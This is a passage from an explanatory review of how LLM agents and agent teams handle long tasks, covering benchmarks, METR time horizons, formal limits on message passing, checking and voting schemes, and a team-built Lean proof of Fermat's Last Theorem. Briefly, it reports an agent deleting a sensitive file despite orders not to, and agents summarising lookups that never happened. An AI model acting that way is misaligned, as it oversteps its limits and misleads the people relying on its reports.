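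These edits turned 18% of failed attempts on AssistantBench and 28% on GAIA into successes. In a different framework, on school maths, they fixed 49%. They confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the diagnoses, depending on the task. DoVer can't improve an executor's abilities, so a browsing agent that can't search within a page may keep failing whatever the orchestrator tells it.

Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same run. Suppose the date program reaches the user with its leap-year bug. Either correcting the coder's rule or telling the tester to try 29 February would have saved the run, so the repairs support two diagnoses, a coding error and a missing check. A successful repair shows that a change was sufficient, but it doesn't identify a single cause.

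CausalFlow applies a similar test to single agents, trying up to three corrections at each step. Bonagiri and colleagues count 555 repairs among 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but they ran the corrected version only for the 201 repairs to code and used a model to predict the outcome of the other 354. On the coding problems, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while having the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3%. So, at least on short programs, an agent can often fix a failure without knowing which step caused it.

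## Experiments that make the task longer

Traces of failed runs show what went wrong, but not whether the same mistakes would have been rarer in a shorter task. Three studies from 2026, each using a single agent, tested this by keeping the kind of task fixed and adding steps. Their results still matter for teams, because an orchestrator is also an agent, and on a long task it has to make many choices that depend on one another.

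### Ways to add steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, built four kinds of task that a program can generate at any length and grade exactly. In three of them, the agent only follows instructions to update several account balances, track one variable through a series of assignments, or apply a list of edits to a short string. In the fourth, the agent must use a tool to move a fixed number of hops along a hidden chain of nodes, and it can find the next node only by inspecting the current one. A 16-hop chain therefore takes 16 steps that the agent cannot skip, combine or do in parallel. That is much deeper than the command-line tasks that Huang and colleagues measured, most of which needed three turns or fewer.

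Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks from existing environments. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot. They define a task's length as the fewest useful actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent that retries the same click 50 times doesn't make the task longer. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

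Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent can't avoid, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task or two or three filters in a database query. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one job, and the agent may also have to check that the second task hasn't undone the first. They consider depth extension better suited to operating-system and database tasks, and breadth extension better suited to web and robot tasks. Joining two shopping tasks makes the job longer but adds little sequential dependence, since neither purchase needs the result of the other.

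*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn et al., 2026) introduces three small games in which a program can calculate the best move at any point. In GridWorld, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. In TreeWorld, it searches a tree for a value by opening one node at a time. In ListWorld, it deletes items from a list, from left to right, until the list matches a target. For example, if the list is 3, 8, 5, 1, 6 and the target is 3, 5, 6, the agent first deletes the 8 at position 1, counting from zero. This moves the unwanted 1 from position 3 to position 2. If the agent overlooks the shift and deletes position 3, it loses the 6 and can't put it back.

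### How fast success falls

Mittal ran nine models, from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and analysed 10,664 runs. The decline was steepest on the tool task. The table shows the share of runs in which each model reached the end of the chain.

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
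| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Most of the nine models fell from near-perfect success to near zero within 16 steps. Mittal writes that all of them did, but two did badly even on two hops, and Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16 hops than on four. All the percentages match multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, and small differences between them mean little. Mittal's budget ran out before testing longer chains.

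Mittal argues that success follows a geometric law, in which every step has the same chance $r$ of succeeding, so a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $r^H$. This law fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped suddenly, as it did for the stronger models on the tool task. Qwen2.5-72B finished 87% of the eight-hop chains, so with a constant error rate it should have finished about 76% of the 16-hop chains ($0.87^2$). It finished only 13%, so the later hops were harder than the earlier ones.

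The projections to well-known benchmarks in the same work are unreliable. From an average $r$ of 0.61, Mittal estimates 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks. But $0.61^8$ is about 2%, and a geometric law that gives 42% at eight steps would give nearly 0% at a hundred.

HORIZON's results follow a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues plot success against task length for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three runs. Success held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. On web tasks it collapsed after very little lengthening, and on robot tasks it declined steeply from the start. It held up for longer on operating-system and database tasks. After the drop, the gap between the two models narrowed in every domain except the robot tasks.

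This ordering is hard to interpret, because one level of lengthening adds a whole task to a web job but only a few actions to a database query. Joining tasks also lowers the success rate even when they don't interfere with each other. An agent that completes each of three independent tasks 60% of the time will complete all three about 22% of the time. The drop on the web tasks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents lose track of the task during a long run.

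Rakhsha and colleagues compared the success rate on whole tasks with the accuracy of single steps, counting a step as accurate if it was one of the best moves available. Even where Qwen3 models almost never finished the task, more than 60% of their steps were accurate. The gap was especially large in ListWorld, probably because one wrong deletion there makes success impossible.

### Whether a long history is to blame

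A longer task usually also gives the model more text to read, and either could cause the decline. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to, and the information a system keeps between steps. The three can vary independently, since software that summarises as it goes can let a short-context model work through a long task.

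Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text. On the three task families without tools, the agent got the same operations in three formats. In the natural format, each operation arrived in its own turn and the agent kept the full history. In the compressed format, the agent kept only a carried-over state and a window of recent turns. In the single-prompt format, all the operations arrived at once.

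The natural format did best at every length. Each doubling of the task's length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural format and by 0.50 in the compressed one. At those rates, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on two steps would succeed 41% of the time on 32 steps in the natural format and 20% in the compressed one. With everything in a single prompt, success started lower but fell about as fast as in the natural format.

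Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The compressed format shortened the text but also removed information, including the agent's earlier reasoning, so the experiment can't show the effect of shortening the text without losing information.

Rakhsha and colleagues came closer to that test. At each step, their program could tell the agent the exact state of the game, such as its position on the grid, and could then delete the history, since the state contained everything the agent needed to choose the best move. Deleting the history helped the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. On ListWorld, GPT-4o also showed signs of doing worse without its history, while the Gemma 3 models did better. So a long history hurt small models, but larger ones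 got something useful from it beyond the current state. Mittal suggests that an agent relies on the record of its own reasoning, which would explain this.

The effect also depended on the game. Deleting the history helped most in ListWorld, where old versions of the list distract the agent, and hurt in GridWorld. An exact state helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't opened, and made little difference in GridWorld.

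Magentic-One's orchestrator clears its agents' memories when it replans, and MacNet passes on only finished work. Both designs rely on a compact record being more useful than the history behind it. In these games, that was true for small models given a perfect record. Real systems write the record themselves and leave things out, and their models may be large enough to benefit from the history.

### Which mistakes become more common

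In Mittal's experiments, agents typically made their first mistake about a third of the way through a run and rarely recovered. The share of accurate steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising risk of error, but an early mistake also spoils the steps that build on it, so accuracy would fall even if new mistakes were no more likely later. In 21% of runs, the agent produced at least one output that the program couldn't read as a valid action, and this share rose with task length.

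Wang and colleagues sorted HORIZON's failures into seven types. Four types, which made up 72.5% of the failures, arise while the agent carries out the task: misjudging the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning badly and building on earlier errors. The other three are false assumptions, information that no longer fits in the context, and what they call catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its context. For example, one agent had orders not to modify sensitive system files but later ran a script that deleted one. A larger context window wouldn't have prevented this, because the order was still in context.

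Wang and colleagues report that planning errors and memory problems come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their chart of failure types doesn't show this, because it divides the failures by domain and combines all task lengths. A language model labelled the failures and agreed well with one human annotator on 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84). Two human annotators agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the categories leave room for judgement.

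### What an orchestrator inherits

An orchestrator can make the same kinds of mistakes. It must produce a valid choice of agent at each activation, so it can fail on format like any other agent, as AgentVerse's recruiter did in MASLab's tests. It must also remember the user's original constraints while reading one report after another. Wang and colleagues cite an incident in which two email agents relayed messages to each other indefinitely because neither checked for loops. An orchestrator that keeps alternating between coder and tester has the same problem.

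Other findings apply less directly to orchestrators. An orchestrator makes fewer choices than the agents below it. If each activation covers ten tool calls, a 160-call task needs only 16 choices. An orchestrator's mistakes are also often easier to undo. If it calls the tester before the coder has finished, it wastes an activation but can call the coder next, whereas a wrong deletion in ListWorld is final. However, an orchestrator usually sees only what its agents report. The agent in Mittal's tool task reads the next node directly from the tool, while an orchestrator may receive a confident summary of a lookup that never happened.

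LUMINA tests something close to a perfect orchestrator. In one condition, the program gave the agent a small subtask on an optimal path at every turn, so the agent no longer had to plan ahead. Magentic-One's orchestrator tries to do the same when it writes the next instruction. These hints generally raised the success of the Qwen3 models, by about the same amount across model sizes. But in ListWorld they barely helped the Gemma 3 models, which gained much more from being given the exact state and a shorter history. Good instructions are of limited use to an agent that loses track of what it has already changed.

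Mittal's table allows a rough estimate of whether a team could get further along a chain than one agent. An orchestrator could give four new agents four hops each, with each agent passing on only the name of the node it reached. If every agent did as well as a lone agent does on a four-hop chain, Llama-3.3-70B would finish about three quarters of the 16-hop chains, where alone it finished none. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 never failed on four hops, so they would finish nearly all the 16-hop chains. Even if their true success rate on four hops were only 80%, which is possible even after 15 perfect runs, they would finish 41%, more than the 7% to 27% they managed alone.

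Nearly all of this predicted gain comes from the sudden drop at longer lengths. If every hop were equally likely to fail, dividing the chain would change nothing, because the same 16 hops would still have to succeed. The calculation also assumes perfect hand-offs. That is reasonable when agents pass on one node name, but less reasonable for the account task, where each agent would have to pass on every balance correctly. At hand-offs, Liu's chains of agents lost much of what they had learned.

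Mittal didn't run this experiment. None of the three studies varied the number of agents, so they can't show whether a team's success falls faster or more slowly than a single agent's as the task grows. To test that, researchers would have to run both a single agent and a team on the same chains, at every length and with equal budgets.

### Tasks measured in human hours

Results from METR, the AI evaluation organisation, seem to point the other way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 50% of the time. The best models reached a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. According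 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months.

These lengths are in human working time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt the tasks, and the typical time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, and METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

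METR also tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By that standard, some of HORIZON's joined-up tasks would hardly count as long.

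### How both results can hold

METR's fitted curve also falls as tasks get longer. Each new generation of models moves the curve to the right, so the task length at which an agent fails half the time keeps growing. Mittal's data cover models from a single point in time, most of them small or old by late 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and HORIZON's two models from 2025. Their failures on 16-hop chains are poor evidence about the models METR tested in November.

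The units also differ. A person could probably look up 16 linked records in a few minutes, so Mittal's hardest tool task would be very short on METR's scale. A task that takes a person a day may require few dependent decisions from an agent. METR observes that agents often write code in one go where people write it in stages, and that agents need to look up less.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

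A third difference is the chance to recover from mistakes. When a program crashes, the agent learns that something is wrong and, from the error message, often where. An agent that misapplies an edit to a string gets no such signal, and every later edit builds on the wrong string. An agent can therefore make mistakes in a software task with many dependent steps and still succeed, as long as it notices them in time.

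METR's results suggest that most of GPT-5's failures came from particular tasks it couldn't do, rather than from an equal risk of a slip at every step. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them. An agent that always fails a task may be missing a skill, and dividing the work among copies of the same model wouldn't supply it.

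A scaffold is the program that gives the model its tools and runs the loop. According to the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. METR chooses a scaffold and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks first, while Mittal deliberately used a plain ReAct loop.

METR's figure measures what one model can do in such a scaffold, so a team that divides a three-hour task among several agents now has to beat a single agent that could probably finish it alone.

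METR's time horizons are less certain than the rate at which they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human data. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. A horizon measured at 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

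The horizons also apply only to tasks with answers that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Teams of agents face the same difficulty, because an orchestrator can recover from a bad step only if it gets a signal that the step was bad.

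*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated to METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain part of this gap, because it predicts METR's horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the measured horizon for any system. Even so, a gap this large suggests that an agent's horizon on well-specified software tasks greatly overstates how long it can work reliably on messier ones.

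## Formal arguments: lost information, compounding errors and checks

Two mathematical arguments predict that teams of agents will struggle with long tasks. The first is that agents lose information when they pass messages, and the second is that small errors accumulate over many steps. Both are mathematically sound, so their relevance depends on how well their premises describe real agents.

### What a message can contain

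The argument about lost information rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a task, $C$ everything a single agent would have in its context, and $M$ a message that some agent writes after reading $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. If $M$ depends on $Y$ only through $C$, then

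$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

The two sides are equal only when $M$ keeps all the information in $C$ about $Y$. A reader can't recover omitted information by studying the message more closely.

Tran and Kiela turn the inequality into a claim about accuracy. Take any method of answering from $M$. An agent that has $C$ could write $M$ itself and then apply the same method, so it would make the same errors at the same rate. Its best method must be at least that good:

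$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

Here $P_e$ is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve with the given text. A single agent with the full context could always imitate the team, so they expected it to outperform the team when both used the same number of thinking tokens, and in their experiments it mostly did.

### From one message to a whole team

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend the argument to any arrangement of agents. In the paper's first version, from March 2026, the agents receive signals from outside, such as the user's request or the output of a tool. They pass messages to one another, and the last agent chooses an action $A$. Let $Z$ stand for all the outside signals together and $\ell(A,Y)$ for the loss from choosing $A$ when the right answer is $Y$. If $V(Z)$ is the lowest average loss that any planner could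 reach after seeing $Z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \ge V(Z)$$

So no team can beat one ideal planner that sees the same signals. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The agent graph has no cycles. This excludes very little, because a cycle in a folded graph unfolds into a line of activations.
- The agents' messages and random choices contain nothing about $Y$ that $Z$ lacks.
- The single planner sees the signals of all the agents at once.
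- The planner makes perfect use of them, however long they are and however much calculation that takes.

Ao and colleagues prove that when all the agents work from the same evidence, the best team can do no better than two agents, one that compresses the evidence into a single message of the permitted length and one that acts on it. Adding roles or rounds between those two does not improve the result. Each hand-off in a chain can lose information but cannot recover what was already lost. For example, if the first agent knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and each hand-off reverses it 10% of the time, the message is right 90% of the time after one hand-off, 82% after two and 66% after five.

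Ao and colleagues also ran such chains on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly alone, 41.2% in a chain of two agents and 22.5% in a chain of five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This test is extreme because only the first agent saw the question, and its prompt told it to analyse the question without answering. Most real teams forward the user's request, so they should lose much less accuracy. The message format also affected accuracy. On 50 of the questions, a chain of three agents scored 58.1% when it passed on prose and 75.2% when it passed on a probability for each option.

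### Two providers and a hundred slots

The ideal planner in the theorem can see every record, but a real coordinator often starts with short reports and can go back to the records with extra work. The October 2026 revision by Ao and colleagues analyses this case using a scheduling problem in which two providers must offer the same time slot.

Suppose there are 100 possible slots, numbered 00 to 99, and two providers each have exactly one free. A different specialist reads each provider's record and may send the coordinator only one digit of the free slot's number. If both specialists send the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible. The coordinator may then need ten checks of the form "is this provider free at 47?" to find out whether the providers share a free slot. If one specialist sends the first digit and the other sends the second, only one slot fits both reports,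 and two checks are enough.

The reports are equally long and accurate in both designs. They differ only in how well they fit together, which neither specialist could judge from its own record. The coordinator also can't replace the checks by thinking harder about the reports. Suppose the first digits match and the providers share a slot, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. A coordinator that makes no checks will name that slot at most 10% of the time, and one that makes four checks will name it at most 50% of the time.

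### A fully informed planner that ignored its own arithmetic

The weakest premise is that the single planner uses its information perfectly. Ao and colleagues split a planner's risk of failure into $V(H) + e(H)$, where $H$ is the information it has, $V(H)$ is the risk that even an ideal planner would face, and $e(H)$ is the extra risk from using the information badly. The theorems limit only $V$. A team with a higher $V$ can still beat a single agent in practice if the team's $e$ is low enough.

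Tran and Kiela allow for this in their argument. If a long or cluttered context means the model effectively uses only a degraded version of $C$, the inequality no longer guarantees that the degraded version is better than a teammate's message. The message never contains more information than $C$, but it may be easier to use. For example, the number 62,615,533 determines its two prime factors, but a model that receives "7,907 times 7,919" will answer questions about the factors far more reliably. However, some agent has to write that message, so the team benefits only if its members can each handle their part of the material better than one agent can handle the whole.

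*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) shows a real planner falling short in this way. Groups of agents worked on planning problems in which each member saw only part of the facts. In one set, a leader and two workers had to divide ten tasks without exceeding anyone's time or the shared resources. For comparison, a single planner received all the facts, already merged, and decided in one step.

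In one kitchen problem, the single planner considered giving three jobs to agent 0. It added up the times, 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and marked the plan as unacceptable because the total exceeded the limit of 6. It then assigned agent 0 all three jobs anyway. The group facing the same problem didn't submit a plan like this, because its members objected to proposals that exceeded the limits they could see.

No information was missing in this example, so the failure comes entirely from $e$, but this is a single case. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, with and without mathematical tools, on three sets of problems, and the single planner had the higher average score in 35 of the 42 comparisons. All seven exceptions were on the task-division problems. Only three of them were clearly larger than chance, all from smaller models with tools.

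The group was also at a disadvantage because its facts were scattered among its members. When Wang and colleagues gave every member all the facts on the task-division problems, the group beat the single planner with all four models they tried. With GLM-4.7 and no tools, it scored 79.5% of the best possible result, against 58.5% for the single planner. Since the members had the same facts as the planner, this gain looks like a reduction in $e$. It doesn't show that the reduction requires several agents, because the group could talk for up to six rounds while the planner had only one. A planner with a second round might have caught its own mistake.

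### When agents bring in something new

The premise that messages add nothing to $Z$ also fails in the common case where an agent opens a web page or runs a test and learns something that wasn't in anyone's context. Ao and colleagues prove that an additional signal can never make the ideal planner worse, and that for some decisions it helps whenever it isn't redundant. Running the program can therefore lower $V$, which rereading a draft can't do. In their experiments, a lookup tool raised accuracy on questions about invented entities from 24.3% to 82.7%, but access to Wikipedia didn't improve GPT-4.1-mini's 90.7% score on MMLU.

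This argument supports tools more than teams. A single agent can open the same page, and the theorem then applies to everything either system has gathered. Ao and colleagues conclude that if the team has more tools or sees more documents, a comparison can't show whether the arrangement of agents helped. A team's remaining advantage is practical, because several agents can search at once and none has to read all the results.

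### Multiplying small risks

The other argument starts from the geometric law that Mittal fitted to agents' runs, in which a task of $n$ dependent steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. It assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the result. For $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Dividing the steps among agents does not change this probability of success, and the same would be true on Mittal's chains. Hand-offs can only lower it. If ten agents do ten steps each, and each of the nine hand-offs preserves what the next agent needs 98% of the time, the probability drops to 31%.

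The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose 99% of all steps succeed across a thousand runs of the same 100-step task. If the mistakes fall at random, about 37% of the runs succeed. If ten runs fail at every step and the rest make no mistakes, 99% succeed. If every run fails only at the same one step, none succeed. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor predictor of success on long tasks unless one also knows where the mistakes occur.

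The formula also assumes that nobody notices a mistake. Add a checker that examines every step, catches 90% of errors and allows one retry. A step now succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the checker catches it and the retry is right:

$$0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.9989$$

Over 100 steps, this gives about a 90% chance of finishing. That chance falls to one half after about 69 steps without the checker and about 635 with it. A modest check makes a much longer task feasible, although the probability still falls with every step.

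### When a check helps less

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are calculated from invented rates.

| Check on a task of 100 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| After every step, catching 90% of errors, with one retry | 90% |
| After every ten steps, redoing all ten | 84% |
| Once at the end, redoing everything | 57% |
| After every step, but catching only half of the errors | 60% |
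| After every step, but the retry repeats the mistake half the time | 58% |
| After every step, also flagging 10% of correct steps, which the agent tries again | 81% |
| The same, but the agent replaces half of the flagged correct steps with wrong ones | 0.6% |

Late checks lead to more rework because the agent has to redo everything after the mistake, and the new attempt can also fail. This calculation is still optimistic because it assumes that the agent can start again from a clean copy, which may not be possible after it has overwritten a file or sent an email.

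Correlated errors make both checking and retrying less effective. A checker that runs on the same model as the worker may overlook the same mistakes, and a worker that misunderstood the instruction will probably misunderstand it again on the retry. A test that runs the code avoids the first problem because its result doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it doesn't keep the worker from repeating its misunderstanding.

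False alarms do the most damage when agents give in to them. The last row of the table shows a far worse result than having no check at all. This resembles the maths discussions in AgentVerse, where GPT-3.5 abandoned correct answers after mistaken criticism, though the rates in the table are invented and much harsher. An extra reviewer can therefore lower a team's chance of success on a long task even if it catches most errors.

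An agent can also ignore a correct check, as the kitchen planner did. In the task-division problems, Wang and colleagues gave some groups a solver that calculates the best plan from the agents' estimates. With GPT-5.1, the solver's last plans would have scored 96.7% of the maximum, but the groups never submitted exactly what it proposed and scored 76.1%.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests frequent checking on an unusually large scale. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out a whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

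Their system, MAKER, calls a model separately for every move. In each call, the model receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. MAKER has no answer key, so it checks each move by voting, sampling answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. It also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues had found that such answers were more often wrong.

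If each sample is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong samples agree with one another, an answer that must lead by $k$ votes is correct with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and a required lead of $k = 3$ votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the full puzzle has a 99.9% chance of success. With a single sample per move, it would have practically no chance. With $p = 0.99$, the chance of success is only 34% for a lead of three votes but 99% for a lead of four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step than short ones.

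MAKER solved the puzzle with no errors, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. During the run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of such steps.

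Meyerson and colleagues present the result as a case of "multi-agent advantage", where a multi-agent system solves a problem that no monolithic single agent can. The claim holds only for an agent that has no tools and must write out every move in one go. A single agent that can run code could solve the puzzle with a few lines of Python. All the activations also used the same model and nearly the same prompt, so folding would merge them into one node with an arrow to itself. The system could equally count as one agent that forgets everything except the position after each move. The experiment is strong evidence for small steps, a short and complete state, and frequent checks, but not for the claim that agents with different roles work better together.

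### Moves that most votes get wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time on some step and its wrong answers are all the same, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of selecting the right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces on a row of $2n+1$ cells have to swap sides. The puzzle takes only $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, or 195 for $n = 13$. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Often it chose the right move but left out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. With one move per activation and a vote as in MAKER, it solved 76% of the puzzles at $n = 11$, 16% at $n = 12$ and none at $n = 13$.

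Their remedy is to look ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model predicts the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made, then votes. This solved 76% of the puzzles at $n = 13$, though it used almost five times as many tokens as plain voting. Starting from the earlier position helped most, because a model that fails on a hard move when that move comes first often gets it right as part of a longer sequence. Different models also failed on largely different moves, so mixing models might help, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

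### The plan that every prompt contained

Both puzzle experiments supplied the strategy in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues did this on purpose, to test whether models can follow clear instructions separately from whether they can work out what to do. Their model never had to divide the task into steps, decide how many there were, or change the approach when something unexpected happened, all of which the orchestrator has to do on most real tasks.

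Voting is harder to apply to planning. In the Towers of Hanoi, every move has one right answer, so correct votes match exactly. If ten agents each plan the date program, they will probably write ten different plans, several of them good. Counting matching answers would be of little use, so another model would have to judge which plans are equivalent or better, and that judge can be wrong. Reliable execution can't make up for a bad plan. If the plan is sound 70% of the time and the task fails without a sound one, the system succeeds at most 70% of the time, even with perfect execution. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version that also votes on how to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but they leave general planning to future work.

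### Choosing the next agent without a plan

An orchestrator that picks one agent at a time has a related problem, because a policy like Puppeteer's can use only the information in the current state. In the Towers of Hanoi, the disks' position, the last move and the strategy are enough to choose well, but in a software project the latest draft and test result usually aren't enough.

Suppose the planner of the date program intends to add several calendars later and wants all the date rules in one module. After a few activations, the state contains only the current code and a failed test for leap years. An orchestrator that reads this state will call the coder, which adds a special case and passes the test. When the next calendar is added, someone has to undo that patch. Each choice was reasonable given what the orchestrator could see, but work was wasted because the state didn't include the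 plan. Magentic-One's ledger is one way to keep the plan in the state, provided that the orchestrator updates it when the facts change.

An orchestrator with a complete state can still choose badly if it judges each choice by its immediate effect. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre that has room for eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. A specialist can report whether one particular provider is free, or whether any provider is free. The first report sometimes completes the schedule immediately. The second doesn't name a provider, but if the answer is yes, the coordinator knows which record to open next. In their model, choosing the reports that complete the most plans immediately can make the remaining plans arbitrarily more expensive to finish than necessary.

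Training on the final result, as in Puppeteer, should in principle discourage such choices, because a choice that causes trouble later lowers the return of the whole run. But Puppeteer's training runs had at most four steps. The nearest experimental evidence on looking ahead comes from the checkers puzzle. When Pushkin and Abbé removed the prediction of future moves from their method and kept the rest, o4-mini's success rate at $n = 13$ fell from 76% to 28%. An orchestrator could likewise sketch the next few activations before choosing one, though predicting what an agent will report is much harder than predicting where a checker will land.

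## Long projects that agent teams have finished

In the puzzle experiments, the model received a strategy in advance and the system could check each move. Agent teams finished several much larger projects in 2026, most of which also began with a plan people had already worked out. The largest produced computer-checked mathematical proofs, and another produced a working compiler. These projects are strong evidence that agent teams can complete jobs with tens of thousands of parts, but weaker evidence that a team was needed, because the companies that ran them rarely gave the same job to one agent.

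### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. The formal proof must include steps that the original leaves out, so it is far longer.

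Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, containing about 29,500 theorems, and used about six billion output tokens. Anthropic's day-by-day account of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon.

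The agents built on a lot of earlier human work, though. Their proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published exposition of Wiles's argument, and they adapted 106 files from existing formalisation projects.

Their first attempts failed. The agents made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic attributes the eventual success to switching to a platform that gave the agents a shared graph of everything that still needed proving.

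### Proving a step before the steps it depends on

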